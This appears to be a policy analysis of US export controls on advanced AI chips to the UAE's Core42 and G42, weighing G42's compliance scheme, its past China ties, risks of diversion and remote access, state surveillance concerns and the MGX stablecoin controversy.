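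The strength of the argument depends on whether the UAE would really switch. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. If the UAE would stay committed however many chips it received, the United States could have asked for more in return for the July rule without losing a customer. Supporters could reply that the UAE committed to American technology because it expected to get the chips.

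The UAE has also reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American data centres, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Speakers at the June dinner put the commitment at 5.7 GW of computing capacity, to be built in the United States by the UAE and its partners. That would exceed the 5 GW planned for the Abu Dhabi campus, but it includes the partners' share and is so far only a commitment.

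The speakers also said the UAE was ahead of schedule on a wider pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Business Council counted more than $100 billion in the first year. An even pace would be $140 billion a year, so the UAE may be ahead only if it planned to start slowly.

BIS also gave military reasons. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and BIS said the UAE had played a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. These are reasons to reward an ally and have little to do with whether Core42 can keep chips secure.

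Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has focused on security. In July he argued that the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security and disputed commentary he called "inaccurate", according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). At the June dinner he had stressed the need for a "verified" system of controls. Supporters can argue that a company that depends on further American shipments has good reason to let American officials inspect its data centres, and that a Chinese supplier would give those officials no such access.

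The case for supplying Core42 was easier to make under the old system, when the Commerce Department could attach security and reporting conditions to each licence, as it did in November 2025. The July rule contains no cybersecurity or reporting conditions specific to Core42. BIS can decline to renew its approval in April, but until then inspection depends heavily on what G42 has voluntarily agreed to do.

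### G42's compliance scheme

G42 keeps controlled American chips under a set of security measures it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments. The company limits who can enter the buildings and log in to the machines, screens staff, keeps records of activity and separates regulated systems from others. The measures draw on a standard US government catalogue of security controls.

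On 23 February 2026 G42 announced plans to add a more ambitious monitoring system, the Assurance Compute Framework. Its main feature is a "Common Operating Picture", a continuous record of where the American chips are, who controls them and what G42 has authorised them to do. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process.

If a Core42 customer rented 500 processors under this system, the location check should confirm that the machines were still in the right building, and the usage records should show how much work they had done. This would make it hard to move the servers to an unauthorised buyer (known as diversion) without being noticed. It would be less useful against a customer secretly acting for someone else. Detecting that depends on identity checks, and Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic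 affairs, told Congress that the scheme would include them.

Helberg praised the scheme as a voluntary pilot that "could allow" American policymakers to confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly. The UAE Embassy also calls it a pilot, but says every token and workload is already tracked. G42's announcement is the better guide to what existed in February, and it mostly describes plans.

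It is less clear who checks G42's work. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments" for the Regulated Technology Environment. He did not name an auditor, and neither did G42 in its February announcement. The monitoring data would come from G42's own systems, so American officials would need someone independent to check the data against the machines in the building. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who could do this, but its July rule does not require visits to Core42's sites.

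## The case against, and the evidence on each disputed point

Critics say the United States has given a group with past ties to China easy access to the best American AI chips, in a country where American officials have few ways to see who uses them. Most of their arguments concern Core42's parent, G42, or the UAE as a whole, and few are about Core42 itself.

Members of both American parties have objected. In January 2024 the Republican-led House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked for export controls on G42 and related companies. After the July 2026 rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that G42 was getting licence-free chips "despite reported concerns about the diversion of sensitive technology to China", according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The House committee's current chairman, John Moolenaar, has focused on Chinese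 companies that rent chips abroad. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", but did not mention the UAE.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that every new data centre abroad adds a route for diverting chips, and that countries with cheap power may not stay aligned with the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, objects that chips are already scarce and that sending them to the UAE slows American AI development, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the July rule would not compromise American data centre construction, but the rule set no limit on Core42's purchases and reserved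 no chips for American buyers.

Enforcement is another weak point. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) contrasts G42's new access with a remark by the head of BIS that the agency's enforcement is understaffed. A mistake would also be hard to reverse, because a Chinese military supplier that trained a model on rented processors would still have the model after Core42 closed its account.

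David Sacks dismissed such concerns as "bogus" in March 2026. The National (2026) reported his argument that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centres if they were serving China. The attacks suggest that Iran sees the UAE as an American ally, but they are weak evidence of who rents processors there, since Iran would not necessarily know, and the data centres it damaged belonged to Amazon.

### G42's links with China

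G42 used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. It also worked with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, on a genetic dataset of the UAE's population. In 2020 it was involved in distributing BGI's Covid-19 tests in Nevada, and some US officials worried about the privacy of the data. A fund associated with G42 bought a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

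In November 2023 The New York Times reported that US officials were worried about G42's dealings with Huawei and BGI. G42 then said it would phase out its Huawei equipment. In February 2024, a month after the House committee's request, G42 said it had divested its investments in China. Members of the committee were not satisfied, and in July they asked the government to review G42's foreign ties in connection with Microsoft's investment.

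A more serious allegation is that G42 passed on American technology that improved China's missiles. The Bismarck Cables (2026), a newsletter, attributes this claim to US intelligence. The intelligence is not public and the newsletter is second-hand, so the evidence is much weaker than for the Huawei and ByteDance ties, which G42 has largely acknowledged in its own announcements.

Some of G42's promises are easier for an outsider to check than others. A share sale leaves records, but confirming that the Huawei equipment is gone would require inspecting the data centres, and no inspection could show that G42's former partners had given back what they learned. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department acknowledged progress on G42's "already operational" Regulated Technology Environment, the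 company's security scheme for American chips. The statement endorses how G42 guards its chips now, but it does not confirm that the Chinese ties are over. Microsoft has the right to audit G42's use of its technology, but no public audit appears to cover the divestment. The Edge Singapore says only that G42 "has sought to disengage" from Huawei, and the public evidence does not support a stronger claim.

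Core42 is not named in any of these allegations, and G42 created it only a month before The New York Times published its report. The BGI project belonged to G42's health work, most of which is now in a separate company, M42. The Huawei allegations are more relevant, because Core42 inherited G42 Cloud's business and may have inherited Huawei equipment with it. Core42 now advertises only American processors, but it has not published an inventory that would show what networking or storage equipment it uses.

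### Diversion and remote access

China could benefit from chips in the UAE if someone moved them out of the country or a Chinese customer used them over the internet. Inspectors can check for missing hardware by counting it. A GB300 rack draws about as much power as a hundred homes, so it would be hard to move or run in secret.

Counting chips does not help when users "dial in remotely", as the researcher Lennart Heim put it in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. If a Chinese developer set up a company in a third country and rented 1,000 processors from Core42, an inspector in Abu Dhabi would find every processor in its rack, running normally. The inspector would need to know who owned the customer, who paid the bill and perhaps what the processors were calculating. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that shell companies can hide the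 real beneficiaries of chips sold to China, and they could also hide the real customer behind a cloud contract.

US export rules did not cover this kind of rental for years, and BIS advised as much in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS explicit authority over remote access, but the Senate had not voted on its version by the summer, according to Gear Live.

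The Trump administration then issued a new rule, which took effect on 19 November. BIS acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

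"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. In January 2026, under an earlier rule, BIS began considering sales to China of chips rated below 21,000 TPP, a class that includes Nvidia's older H200 (Federal Register, 2026). The GB300 is above that ceiling, so it would take fewer than 572 of them to exceed 12 million TPP (12 million divided by 21,000 is about 571). They would fill less than eight racks and make up under 2% of the 35,000 that G42 received permission in November 2025 to import.

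Core42's place on the July list does not exempt it from the new control. BIS wrote in July that approval "does not overcome" the controls in part 744 of its regulations, which now include the new one. If a Shanghai company booked ten GB300 racks from Core42 in Abu Dhabi, and Dell knew this when it shipped them, Dell would need a licence. Avoiding the question would not protect Dell, because the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

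Core42 could also sign the customer after the racks arrive. The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else made the transfer, would then need the licence. That could be Core42, or another G42 company if it owned the chips or the site. Any data centre that was already serving such a customer above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future exports.

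Splitting an order between sites might not avoid the rule. Morrison Foerster says BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance work as a single system. Core42 has ten sites worldwide and is developing software that chooses where to run each request, so it may have to work out which sites count as linked.

The rule still allows some Chinese use. A Chinese company can rent less than the threshold, and BIS exempted recommendation systems for shops and social media. Core42 would therefore have to know both who a large Chinese customer was and what it was running. The rule also appears not to cover Core42's sites in the United States, because a domestic delivery is not an export.

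BIS named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The UAE is not among them, but this is weak evidence that BIS considers it safe, since companies there that are not on the July list already needed a licence. The Emirati government has a strong reason to cooperate. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence rules among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. BIS could also downgrade a country's export status, and the UAE's was raised only recently.

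There is no public evidence that chips supplied to Core42 have reached China or that a banned customer has rented them. But Core42 does not publish its customers' nationalities or owners, so outsiders would probably not know if either had happened.

### State control and the ToTok allegations

Sheikh Tahnoon leads a group that stores other organisations' data, and he also leads the government's work on security. Critics fear that the government could use the company to spy on people.

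Their main example is ToTok, a messaging and calling app widely downloaded in several regions. In December 2019 The New York Times reported allegations that the Emirati government used it for surveillance. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The newspaper also reported that G42 was the app's only registered shareholder. Giacomo Ziani, one of ToTok's creators, defended the app in an interview with the Associated Press.

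Owning the shares does not prove that G42 ran the app or saw its users' messages, and the episode happened almost four years before Core42 existed. It is still relevant to Core42 because the group still has the same chairman.

G42 can cite the contractual limits in its agreement with Microsoft, but those limits do not bind the Emirati government, and Microsoft has a large investment in the company it is supposed to check. The promised oversight by both governments has a similar weakness, since Emirati officials would be supervising a company whose chairman is one of the most powerful people in their government.

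State access matters little to an Abu Dhabi government department, which already belongs to the state. It matters more to a private bank, and more still to a foreign government. G42 is seeking foreign governments as customers, and in January 2026 it launched "Digital Embassies", a framework for countries that want to keep control of data they store abroad. These customers could protect themselves from Emirati demands, as from American ones, by keeping the encryption keys outside the provider's control. They would have to rely on trust most when using Core42's private cloud, because Microsoft is not involved in running it.

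State control of Core42 is a weaker argument against supplying it with the chips. Government agencies are also on the July list, so the state can buy the chips without Core42.

### Where to run the most advanced AI

Some critics doubt that the most advanced AI models should run in the Gulf at all, even if no Chinese company has access. One risk is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a leading model takes a vast amount of computing, but the finished weights are a file that a thief could copy and use without repeating the work. A company that runs its model in Abu Dhabi has to load the weights onto machines there, where local staff or an intelligence service might be able to get at them.

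Core42 adds little to the risk of model weights being stolen when it hosts open-weight models such as GPT-OSS, because anyone can already download them. OpenAI's unpublished models at Stargate UAE would be a much more valuable target. Encryption and confidential computing can make theft harder, but protection is largely up to the companies. The Biden administration created an export control for model weights, but the government never enforced it, and BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

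The other risk is that Gulf governments gain leverage over American companies. If OpenAI came to depend on a gigawatt of computing in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could threaten the site's power supply or permits in a dispute. Washington would have leverage too, because the site would still need American chips and software.

The balance depends partly on how much of the world's AI computing is in the Gulf, and that share varies greatly with what one counts. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, 35,000 GB300s each. All 70,000 would draw about 136 MW, well under a tenth of the world's AI computing, which totals far more than 1.4 GW. This count understates the Gulf's capacity because it leaves out chips that American companies have taken to the region, but the present share is probably small.

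The full 5 GW campus would be much bigger. At the same power per chip, it could run between 2 million and 2.6 million processors, depending on whether the 5 GW includes cooling, and it would make up a tenth of a world total of 50 GW. Even at the reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year, G42 and its partners would need four or five years to fill it. The concern about Gulf leverage therefore applies mainly to the later phases, which the UAE may now spread over several sites because of the Iranian attacks.

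Supporters reply that the UAE would otherwise build with Chinese suppliers. This is more plausible for everyday AI services than for training the most advanced models. BIS's decision to consider H200 sales to China suggests that buyers there still want an older American chip. If so, Chinese manufacturers are unlikely to have enough better chips to fill a 5 GW campus abroad. They could probably equip a smaller data centre that runs government chatbots, and American officials would then have no say over who used it.

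The UAE could also own more computing capacity in the United States, as Core42 already does near Buffalo. That would let it train models while keeping the weights and the power supply under American jurisdiction. This arrangement would not suit Core42's sovereign cloud customers, who are paying to keep their data in the UAE.

### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

In 2024, G42 and Mubadala helped found MGX, the investment company whose licence applications BIS promised in July to review favourably. BIS gave no reason specific to MGX for the promise.

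MGX had earlier invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid with USD1, a digital token issued by World Liberty Financial, an affiliate of President Trump's family. USD1 is a stablecoin, so each token is supposed to stay worth one dollar. Issuers normally invest the dollars that buyers pay for the tokens and keep the interest. At an illustrative 4% interest rate, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

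Warren called the July rule "corrupt". She said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, and she cited the president's financial disclosure to say that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal. She and other Senate Democrats called for hearings, and she wanted Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify.

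The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States. That partnership could explain better treatment for the UAE as a whole, but not why BIS singled out MGX. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty dealings had influenced the decision.

A regulation would be unlikely to record an improper motive, so the absence of one from the text does not clear the administration. The payments do not prove that the administration traded chips for them either, since it had been promising the UAE more chips as part of a wider policy. The accusation against Core42 is indirect. The company received its approval in the same rule and belongs to a group that Sheikh Tahnoon controls, but Warren did not say that it had paid anyone. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period, as export control law allows, so it did not have to answer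 objections about MGX before the rule took effect.
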